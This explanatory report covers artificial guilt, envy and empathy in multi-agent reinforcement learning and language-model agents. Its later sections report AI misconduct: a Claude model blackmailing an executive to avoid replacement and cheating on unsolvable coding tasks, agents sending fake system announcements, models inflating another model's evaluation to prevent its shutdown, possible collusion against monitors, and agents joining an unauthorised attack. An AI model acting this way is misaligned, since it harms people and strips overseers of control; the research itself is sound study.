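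A small amount of self-interest would remove this incentive. Suppose the agent's reward also included its own payoff multiplied by a weight w. It would then defect against defectors, earning about 1 × w, and cooperate with cooperators, earning about 3 × w minus the expected penalty. With w above roughly 0.06, it would prefer cooperative partners. This would also protect it from exploitation, at least in a single round, because it would no longer be indifferent between cooperating with a defector and defecting against one.

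Agents can also be designed to relieve guilt in a way that does not itself help anyone else. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, a guilty agent could in principle apologise to its victim, but in the version they analyse it punishes itself instead. It loses γ from its payoff, and the victim gets nothing. Others benefit only if the agent then changes its behaviour, so agents that punish themselves and keep defecting provide no benefit. If the victim received γ, the act of relieving guilt would itself be useful.

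Empathic agents could also avoid their signal by looking away from the partner in distress. In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, a hungry partner added 1.5 to the drive that the agent earned reward for reducing, and a full one added almost nothing. If the agent could turn away, and the program treated an unseen partner as having no drive, turning away would earn the same 1.5 as feeding the partner, without using up a meal. Tampering with a sensor would have the same effect, and so would the partner's disappearance if the program treated a missing partner as having no needs.

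An agent with a limited view could lower the signal by not observing a partner in need. This is an inference from the reward formula, not an observed result. In the original food-sharing experiment, the simulation supplied the partner's energy to the reward at every step, so the agent could not avoid it. A designer who gave agents a limited view could keep the last estimate of an unseen partner's need and let it grow at the normal rate. The signal would then fall only if the agent had evidence that the partner had eaten. An agent could still corrupt that evidence, so the designer should also check the partner's actual state during training.

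Psychologists distinguish guilt from shame partly by the behaviour each motivates. As Cimpeanu and colleagues summarise the research, guilt motivates people to repair the harm they have done, while shame motivates them to hide and escape. A penalty for wrongdoing does not determine whether an agent learns to repair or to escape. If escape is available and loses the agent less reward than repair, ordinary reward maximisation will favour escape.

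### When showing distress pays

Making guilt depend on the partner's guilt protects an agent from open defectors, but it gives defectors a reason to fake guilt. In the ten-round example, a defector without guilt earns 0 from a socially guilty partner. If it could display guilt without losing payoff, its partner would cooperate from the second round on and the defector would earn 27. Cimpeanu and colleagues' six strategies do not include one that fakes guilt. Their agents give up some payoff to observe a partner's guilt, and the guilt they observe is always real.

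Empathy can be exploited in a similar way, since a partner that gets food by looking hungry has a reason to look hungry all the time. Agents in the experiments described earlier could not learn to do this because their displays were automatic. People can benefit from displaying guilt. Cimpeanu and colleagues discuss the view that posture and apologies may prevent punishment by showing that the wrongdoer accepts the group's judgement.

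O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that an organism's psychology affects its fitness only through its behaviour. An evolutionary model can therefore show that a behaviour increases fitness, but not which psychological trait produces it. This makes fakers hard to exclude, because if others reward the display of guilt, selection favours whatever produces the display, with or without the rest of guilt. The same applies to a reinforcement learner, whose policy improves through the results of its actions.

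Honest displays can persist if displaying carries a penalty and a needy agent gains more from help than one that is faking. In the food-sharing task, for example, a meal is worth 2.94 to a hungry partner but only 0.294 to a full one. If displaying hunger carries no penalty, a full partner gains by displaying it too, and the helper soon learns nothing from the display. With a penalty of 1, a hungry partner still gains 1.94 but a full one loses about 0.7. Any penalty between 0.294 and 2.94 would keep the display honest when only the next step matters, but needy agents would have to take the penalty to show their need.

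Honest signalling can require less sacrifice if agents meet again. Suppose a helper detects a faked display with probability q and then withholds future help worth L. Faking is then not worthwhile if q × L exceeds 0.294, and an honest agent loses nothing unless the helper wrongly accuses it. In larger groups, reputation could extend the consequences of faking to dealings with other agents. O'Connor notes that people use gossip about past moral behaviour to choose whom to deal with.

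Shared interests also discourage faking. A full partner that takes a meal from a hungry helper leaves the helper 2.94 worse off, so a partner that gives the helper's drive a weight above 0.1 would not fake hunger in that situation. But the designer cannot assume that every agent cares about the helper, since indifferent agents gain the most from faking.

### Weights in the wrong setting

Designers usually tune a signal's weights in one environment, and those weights may not suit another. In the experiments described earlier, inequity aversion had no clear benefit with seven agents in Cleanup, made low earners in Harvest stop moving, and failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

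Some of these failures follow from the payoffs. In a public goods game where each unit contributed returns *a* to each player, for example, a player needs a guilt weight of at least 1 − *a* to keep contributing fully when everyone else does. If the pool multiplies contributions by 1.6, *a* is 0.4 in a group of four and 0.2 in a group of eight, so the required weight rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when only the group size changes. An agent with a weight of 0.6, which is just enough in the group of four, would not keep contributing fully in the group of eight.

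Rewards can also change scale while a system is in use, for instance because a sensor wears out or demand rises. Altmann and colleagues tested how this affects methods in which agents reward one another. In one such method, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which they add to their rewards. If both agents cooperate, each then receives R + 2x. If only one cooperates, the defector receives T − x and the cooperator receives S + x. R, T and S are the original payoffs. If both defect, each still receives P. Cooperation is the better choice against a defector if x is at least P − S, and against a cooperator if x is at least (T − R)/3.

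With payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a defector and −3 for a cooperator when they meet, a token of 1 is just enough to make cooperating with a defector worthwhile. If every payoff doubles, the token is no longer enough, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. If payoffs more than triple, the token is too small to change the original dilemma, and defecting is better even against a cooperator.

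Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards over 4,000 rounds of training updates, using a steady increase, a gradual decline, large steps, and a wave that repeatedly took rewards close to zero. Agents trained with MATE had cooperated well with fixed rewards, but they lost much of this cooperation under nearly all the changes, even when rewards shrank. The payoff formulas do not explain the loss under shrinking rewards, because a token of 1 is then larger than necessary. LIO, a method in which agents learn how much to reward others, also deteriorated in most of the games.

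Their alternative, DRIVE, has agents exchange differences in reward instead of fixed amounts. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average and sends back the difference, which the two agents use to adjust the rewards they learn from. When one agent exploits another, the adjustment in effect swaps their payoffs:

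| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | 0 |
| Defect | −3 | −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the partner does. It stays better if all the payoffs are multiplied by a positive number or the same amount is added to each. DRIVE agents kept cooperating under three of the four kinds of change. Under the fourth, the wave, cooperation occasionally dropped but quickly recovered.

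This solution to the scaling problem can bring back exploitation and manipulation. The exploited agent learns from a reward of 0, although it really received −3. If a defector announced its rewards but ignored the replies, its victim would learn to keep cooperating, because defecting would bring only −2. Altmann and colleagues discuss the effects of false replies, though their experiments do not include liars. An agent that claims to be worse off than it is lowers the reward its neighbour learns from, much as a false display of distress would. Because each agent uses the most negative reply it receives, one liar in a group may be enough to punish cooperation. Altmann and colleagues suggest random audits and combining replies in a way that is harder to manipulate.

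### Can human data supply the right weight?

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to avoid hand-tuning a guilt weight by deriving it from human data. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as for themselves, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. A partner's bad result reduced a participant's happiness by an estimated 1.118 points more when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had.

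They then trained two agents to take turns making similar choices. When the deciding agent chose the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payoff, the decider lost the shortfall times the guilt weight. The reported total seems to include this guilt penalty, so the last column of the table adds it back.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Gap between the agents' returns | Reported total return | Total with penalty added back |
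|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.55 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.20 | 20.4 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.78 | 20.1 | 23.2 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 1.55 | 18.4 | 21.3 |

People chose the safe option 48% of the time when a partner was affected, and the agents with the human-derived weight came closest to that rate. Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can set the strength of a social reward, but the evidence is weak. The estimated weight of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to 16, and a p-value of 0.44. They acknowledge that the estimate is not significant and treat it as a starting assumption. They also trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118.

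A more basic problem is that the weight's units change. In the human data, 1.118 is a number of happiness points, but in the agents' reward it multiplies a loss of payoff. If participants had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the weight would have been about 0.11, and the agents would probably have chosen the safe option only 10–15% of the time. The close match with human choices therefore looks like a coincidence. Fitting the weight so that the agents' choices match people's would avoid this problem, but the result would still apply only to games like the one used for fitting.

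With the penalties added back, as in the last column, a guilt weight of 1 does not appear to have lowered the pair's total, and a weight of 1.118 lowered it by about 6%. The reported totals, which have the penalties subtracted, fall with every increase in guilt, so they seem to overstate the harm guilt did to the pair.

### Would an owner choose a guilty agent?

So far a designer has chosen the agents' signals, usually with the group's interest in mind. If different people own the agents, each owner can ask whether guilt would make their own agent earn more. In the theory of mental equilibrium, the subject of *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions*, players choose their emotions strategically in this way. The following calculation illustrates the owner's choice using this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is not taken from that theory.

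Suppose each owner cares only about the agent's actual payoff and can choose either a selfish agent or a guilty one, with envy and guilt weights of 0.6. If the agents can see each other's weights, two guilty agents can cooperate and earn 3 each. Any pair with a selfish agent ends in mutual defection and earns 1 each, because guilty agents defect when they expect the other to defect. A guilty agent then never earns less than a selfish one would, and it earns 2 more if the other agent is also guilty and the two manage to coordinate.

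If the weights are hidden, owners have an incentive to switch to selfish agents. Guilty agents cooperate as long as they expect more than 80% of partners to do so. Suppose 90% of agents are guilty and cooperate. A guilty agent earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, while a selfish one earns 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. As owners switch, the share of guilty agents falls below 80%, the remaining guilty agents stop cooperating too, and everyone earns 1. Even when weights are visible in principle, an owner gains by advertising a selfish agent as guilty, so other owners would need some way to inspect it.

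A selfish owner might have a better reason to make an agent envious. In the ultimatum game, if the proposer knows that an envious responder will refuse anything below a third of the money, the responder's owner gets a third instead of almost nothing. If the proposer does not know this, envy only makes the agent turn down money.

*How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, from The Brighter Side of News, describes a related simulation at Michigan State University. Christoph Adami's team simulated human players evolving over 10,000 generations in a public goods game, with AI agents replacing some of each player's neighbours. When the AI agents always cooperated, the simulated players became no more cooperative. When each player could also set how cooperative the nearby agents were, players evolved to make the agents cooperate while defecting themselves.

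The agents bore the cost of their own contributions while the players shared the benefits, so this is not clearly a case of owners choosing kind agents. An owner who pays for an agent's contributions would rather have it defect, because each contribution costs the owner more than it returns. Refusing to give one's own agent guilt is a form of free-riding, as is exploiting other people's agents.

The team had more success with agents that copied the player's behaviour. In a group of five where the pool multiplies contributions by r, contributing one unit normally returns r/5 to the player, who gains only if r is above 5. If two of the other four members copy the player, the player's decision to contribute puts 3 units into the pool and returns 3r/5, so r only needs to be above about 1.7. If all four copy the player, any r above 1 is enough and the dilemma disappears. These agents do not need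 guilt, but they must observe the player accurately, which the team assumed they could do in the simulation.

Copying also makes an agent much harder to exploit than unconditional kindness does. An owner might therefore accept an agent that cooperates only with cooperators, especially if others can verify that it does. Existing results give a self-interested owner little reason to accept an agent whose guilt persists whatever its partner does. In Tennant and colleagues' mixed populations, the prosocial agents generally earned less than the selfish and antisocial ones.

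## Do the findings carry over to language-model agents?

The agents in the earlier experiments had only the information about guilt and sympathy that a designer had built into them. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict huge amounts of human text, so it starts with much information about how guilty, envious and sympathetic people behave. Developers now use these models as agents that negotiate, divide work and give one another instructions.

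Researchers who study language-model agents use "emotion" to mean an emotion named or shown in the prompt, a pattern of activity inside the model that they can strengthen or weaken, or a term in the reward used to train the model. Only the reward term works the way emotion did in the earlier experiments, by changing what the agent learns. Changing the prompt or the pattern of activity alters what an already trained model does, and the effect normally ends when the researcher undoes the change.

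### Training on a moral reward

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) gave a language model moral rewards similar to those they had used with Q-learners. The model was Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. It played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma by reading a description of the game and answering with an action. PPO, the learning method used in the re-run of the Cleanup experiments, then made well-rewarded answers more likely.

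The rewards included the agent's own payoff and the utilitarian and deontological rewards used with the Q-learners. Another combined the agent's own payoff with the deontological penalty for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.

The combined reward adds the self-interest that the deontological Q-learners lacked. Suppose an agent with this reward has a guilt penalty of g and plays with this report's usual payoffs. Against a partner that always cooperates, it gets 3 for cooperating and 5 − g for defecting, so it cooperates if g is above 2. Against a partner that always defects, it never incurs the penalty, and it gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it defects. In theory, then, an agent can be influenced by this kind of guilt and still be hard to exploit.

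Tennant and colleagues found that training changed how the model played, and that some of the moral strategies it learned carried over to four other matrix games. They also rewarded a model for its own payoff until it played selfishly, then switched to a moral reward, which partly reversed the selfish play. This matters because developers often start from a model that already behaves in unwanted ways.

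*MoralReason* (2025) questions how much the transfer proves. The training was long and the test games were very similar to the training game, which makes it hard to show that the model had learned anything general. The deontological penalty teaches something close to a rule, "answer cooperation with cooperation", which applies unchanged in any game with a cooperative and an uncooperative move. A model could follow it in all of those games without weighing anyone's interests. *MoralReason* also criticises the focus on the model's final choice, and instead applies reinforcement learning to the model's moral reasoning.

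Another successor, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), drops reinforcement learning altogether. It uses economic formulas to compute the best move for a selfish player and for a moral one, then trains GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to copy those moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the players move in turn. The moral player comes from an economic theory called *homo moralis*, in which people partly ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In its standard form, a player with morality κ who makes move x against move y values the outcome at

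(1 − κ) × payoff(x, y) + κ × payoff(x, x)

With the earlier payoffs and simultaneous moves, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4κ, so the player cooperates if κ is above 0.5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so the player cooperates if κ is above 1/3. A player with κ above 0.5 therefore cooperates whatever the other does and, unlike the combined agent, has no defence against exploitation.

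Other work on language models has found the same weakness. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports that earlier studies found ethical constraints can make these models more cooperative but may also make them easier for self-interested partners to exploit.

### Steering small models with emotions

Each layer of a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. If these lists differ consistently between texts about anger and other texts, researchers can compute the difference as a direction and add it to the model's numbers while it runs. This method, called activation steering, needs no training and doesn't change the model's parameters.

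In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) used steering to test whether emotions change agents' decisions in games. They derived steering directions for anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise from people's descriptions of emotional events. They set the games, which included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the ultimatum game, in realistic situations taken from strategy games or built around people's occupations.

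They used two measures. Drift is the average change in a decision, as a share of the range of possible responses, so a drift of 0.2 in a yes-or-no choice means steering reversed 20% of decisions. Aligned drift counts a change as positive if it goes the way expected from research on people and as negative if it goes the other way. As a control, they steered the models in a random direction. The table shows results, averaged over the games, for some of the 23 models when they answered without step-by-step reasoning.

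| Model | Drift, emotions | Drift, random direction | Aligned drift, emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 0.346 | 0.349 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4, 4B | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-3, 4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| Average of all 23 models | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Steering the model with emotions produced a drift of more than a fifth of the possible range, but steering it in a random direction produced just as much. Most of the drift therefore seems to come from disturbing the model at all. The aligned drift is the part specific to emotion. It averaged only about 3% of the range under emotion steering and was close to zero under random steering.

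This small effect also varied across games and models. It was strongest for the responder in the ultimatum game, reaching 0.34 in Phi-4 and 0.31 in the larger Llama model, but was almost absent in the Gemma models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it never exceeded 0.09. In an auction game where bidders can keep raising their bids to avoid a loss, it was near zero, and slightly negative in several models. Lin and colleagues conclude that emotion is not a stable way to control these models.

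It is also unclear how well the directions match the emotions they are named after. In a separate check, Lin and colleagues steered models from the Qwen2.5 family one layer at a time and asked them to name their emotion. At a strength of 1, the anger direction made "anger" the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers. The happiness direction did the same for "happiness" in 3 layers, and the other four directions never made their own emotion the most likely answer. The main experiments used strengths from 0.6 to 1.5 but steered a third of the layers at once, which should have a larger effect.

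Step-by-step reasoning increased the drift in 18 of the 23 models. Lin and colleagues suggest that an emotional bias builds up over a long chain of reasoning. But reasoning also increased the drift under random steering in 19 of the 23, so it may amplify disturbances of any kind.

### Desperation and calm in a larger model

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) objects that earlier studies looked for emotions inside language models using texts that named those emotions. The patterns they found might therefore respond to the word "devastated" rather than to a devastating event.

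Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, partly answer this objection. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from their own company, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, recorded its internal activity as it read them, and computed a direction for each emotion. Then they measured activity along these directions on prompts that contained no emotion words. In one, a user says how much of the painkiller Tylenol they have taken. As the amount rose to dangerous levels, activity increased along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction, although only the number in the prompt had changed.

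Steering also changed what the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over an alternative half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated closely (0.85) with how strongly each emotion had been associated with the model's preferences beforehand.

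A summary of the study, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that steering the model changed how often it behaved harmfully. In one set of tests, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. The two directions had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly.

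These results are harder to explain as general disturbance than those for the small models, because two emotions pushed the same behaviour in opposite directions. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Desperation sometimes led the model to cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so the tone of that reasoning did not reveal what was driving the behaviour.

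The directions also behave more like emotions than moods. They track the emotion relevant to the text the model is producing at that moment, which in a story can be a character's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues found no activity that persistently stored the model's own emotional state, although the model can draw on earlier parts of a conversation. They stress that these findings do not imply that the model feels anything.

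All of this evidence comes from one model, and neither blackmail nor cheating on a programming task is a social dilemma. Desperation made the model more willing to gain at someone else's expense, but these tests didn't measure whether calm would make it share an orchard more fairly.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that developers should monitor such states because they help predict when an otherwise well-behaved model will act badly. It proposes checking whether several measures of a state agree and whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If training has shifted the state, the trained and original models should also differ when given the same conversation. The small models' "fear" would probably do poorly on the first check, since models steered towards it did not report fear at the steering strengths used in the games.

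### Emotions in the prompt

Early researchers mostly told models in the prompt what emotion they felt. Mozikov and colleagues did this in the EAI study, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, with models playing strategic games and facing ethical dilemmas. Lin and colleagues object that such clear cues are a poor substitute for emotional evidence in real life, which is often indirect and spread over a long story. A model told to be angry may also just be following an instruction to act angry. The EAI study is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced the ones it tested and newer methods don't tell the model what to feel.

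A prompt can instead show the model someone else's emotion. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. At the start, they told the model whether its partner was known as cooperative, was known as competitive, or had no known reputation. The partner followed either a generous strategy, which rewards cooperation and tolerates some defection, or an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the model cooperating.

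After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A partner with cooperative expressions looked joyful after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. One with competitive expressions did the reverse. Both looked angry when the model exploited them. A third kind always looked neutral.

The first experiment used Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, none of which reasons at length before answering. Across these models and people from an earlier study, the average cooperation rate was 54.6% with partners who showed cooperative expressions and 43.6% with partners who showed competitive ones. Reputation made more difference (58.5% against 33.4%). Strategy made the most, with 74.4% cooperation with generous partners. The paper also gives 33.4% for extortionate partners, but this is probably a copying error, because the other averages imply about 20% to 28%.

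The models differed greatly in what they responded to. The table shows partial eta squared, the share of the variation a factor explains once the other factors' effects are set aside.

| Factor | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 0.957 | 0.318 | 0.717 | 0.183 |
| Reputation | 0.166 | 0.142 | 0.660 | 0.016 |
| Emotion | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.030 | 0.015 |

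By this measure, facial expressions had almost ten times as much effect on Gemini as on Claude. Models and people may differ partly because people vary more for other reasons, which lowers the share of variation that any one factor can explain.

The second experiment used Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length before answering. These models relied mainly on strategy and reputation, and a partner's expression affected them only under some conditions. They also cooperated almost always in a "harmony game", where cooperating is always best for both the player and the group. The older models had not done so reliably, which suggests that some of their apparent skill in the Prisoner's Dilemma came from matching familiar patterns. de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models also differ in size, data and training, so reasoning may not have caused the change.

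A partner can fake an expression without giving anything up. If a model cooperates more with a partner who looks sorry, an extortionate partner can exploit it and then look sorry. Giving more weight to what the partner does is a sensible defence, and the newer models seem to do this more. But they still differed in the last round, when some kept cooperating, which a partner could exploit, and others systematically defected with no future cooperation left to protect.

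### Do language models look after one another?

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how models treat each other without steering or special training, which none of the studies above did. It tested five models, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The paper defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm someone who may have welfare. The work comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its fellowship programme.

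They placed the models in seven realistic settings. Four show the range:

- As a manager, the model directs another agent that receives hostile comments on its code. It can comfort the agent or complain about the reviewer.
- As a coworker, the model shares a computer queue with an agent that can't start its work unless the model gives up some of its own jobs.
- As a peer, the model reads messages from an agent struggling with a difficult mathematical proof.
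- As a researcher, the model designs an experiment that might be bad for the model it studies, such as an impossible task.

Claude showed welfare regard most often overall, 38% of the time, compared with 27–32% for the other models, but the ranking varied by setting. Grok almost never comforted anyone, yet it was the most likely to give up its place in the queue. Claude offered comfort more readily than material help, and GPT did the reverse. A single kindness score would hide this difference, which matters most in a social dilemma, where only material help changes anyone's payoff.

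In the researcher setting, the models sometimes added protections nobody had asked for. When the task was impossible, Claude gave the subject a way to leave in 29% of cases, GPT in 18% and Gemini in 2%. The models also seemed more supportive when they were responsible for the other agent. Together, the three comforted an agent they managed in 43% of cases and supported a struggling peer in 14%.

Cassel and colleagues then tested Claude more closely by giving it a choice between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help a peer, varying only how distressed the peer's message sounded. Claude kept working when the message showed no distress or moderate distress, but nearly always helped when the distress was high or extreme. In a different test, Claude reviewed hostile conversations between agents and could step in, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped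 in when fewer than three others would go unreviewed and did so less often as that number rose, though the number made a difference in only three of the six conversations.

An agent with affective empathy would behave in much the same way. If it gives its partner's distress a weight w, it helps when w times the distress it can relieve exceeds what it gives up by helping. It would therefore switch suddenly to helping as distress increases, and help less when it has to give up more. But a model that had learned from human text how a considerate colleague behaves would show the same pattern, so we can't tell from the resemblance how Claude computes its choice, or whether it computes anything like an emotion.

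### Better treatment for one's own family

Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own developer's line than for other models, while Grok treated other Grok models worse. Averaged over all settings, the gap between own-family and other recipients was at most 13 percentage points, but within a single setting, one model's treatment of different recipients could vary by up to 75 points. Claude's preference appeared in five of the seven settings, though it did not replicate in one of them. Gemini's came mainly from the manager and peer settings.

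Claude's willingness to share depended on the other agent's label rather than its actual model. Cassel and colleagues gave some agents false labels in a setting where agents compete for resources. Claude shared resources 51% of the time with a GPT model labelled as Claude Opus, but only 15% of the time with a Claude Opus model labelled as GPT. It seldom gave the label as a reason. With agents labelled as Claude, it usually described sharing as efficient, and with others it usually said that it had to focus on its own task.

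Earlier experiments showed that cooperators can prosper if they mostly deal with one another. A preference for one's own model family protects cooperators only if the family label reliably identifies them. If agents can choose their own label, an exploiter could claim to belong to the family and collect the benefit. The preference is also unfair to people whose agents have a different label. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender's agent that offers worse terms to customers who use another company's model.

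The distress result creates a similar incentive, since a peer that sounds desperate gets help that a calmer one does not. Recipients in these experiments sometimes tried to deceive. When a model would not give up its place in the queue, a Gemini agent sent it a fake system announcement telling it to cancel its jobs. The models generally recognized such tricks, but a false claim of distress is harder to check than a false announcement.

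### Cooperation against the overseer

In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners who cooperate with each other do well and the prosecutor does badly. Collective return and equality measure only what happens to the players, so by those measures the outcome is a success. The same is true if the players are AI agents and the prosecutor is the human or model that supervises them.

Cassel and colleagues warn that welfare regard could help misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) cooperate with one another. A model that sees standard safety measures such as monitoring, correction and shutdown as harms has a motive to shield other models from them. Many safety schemes have one model check another's work, and these fail if the two collude. This problem would be worse if models favored their own family and both came from the same developer.

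Some evidence suggests that models will protect each other. Cassel and colleagues cite work by Potter and colleagues in which all eight leading models tested acted to save another model from being shut down, for instance by inflating its evaluation. But Cassel's group saw no covert sabotage in their own experiments. On the research tasks they considered most valuable for safety, the models neither refused nor changed the task, apart from Kimi, which refused about 1% of the time. They say that no one has yet established a link between welfare regard and collusion in current models. They also note that too little cooperation is dangerous, because agents can fall into spirals of conflict or each leave a problem to the others.

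Even when models clearly help one another, we cannot tell why from their behaviour alone. A model that shares its resources may be serving a larger goal, following human manners or assuming that everyone is on the same side. One that adds protections to an experiment may be avoiding anything that resembles harm, whoever is affected. The reasons models give may also be inaccurate, as Claude's explanations for favouring its own family suggest.

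In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and attributed their participation to "a general inclination to help their peers". Some agents had sacrificed their own scores to test techniques for the rest. Cassel and colleagues point out that the agents may instead have regarded the whole group as themselves. If so, they were not acting out of altruism, and training models to care less about other agents would not have prevented the attack.
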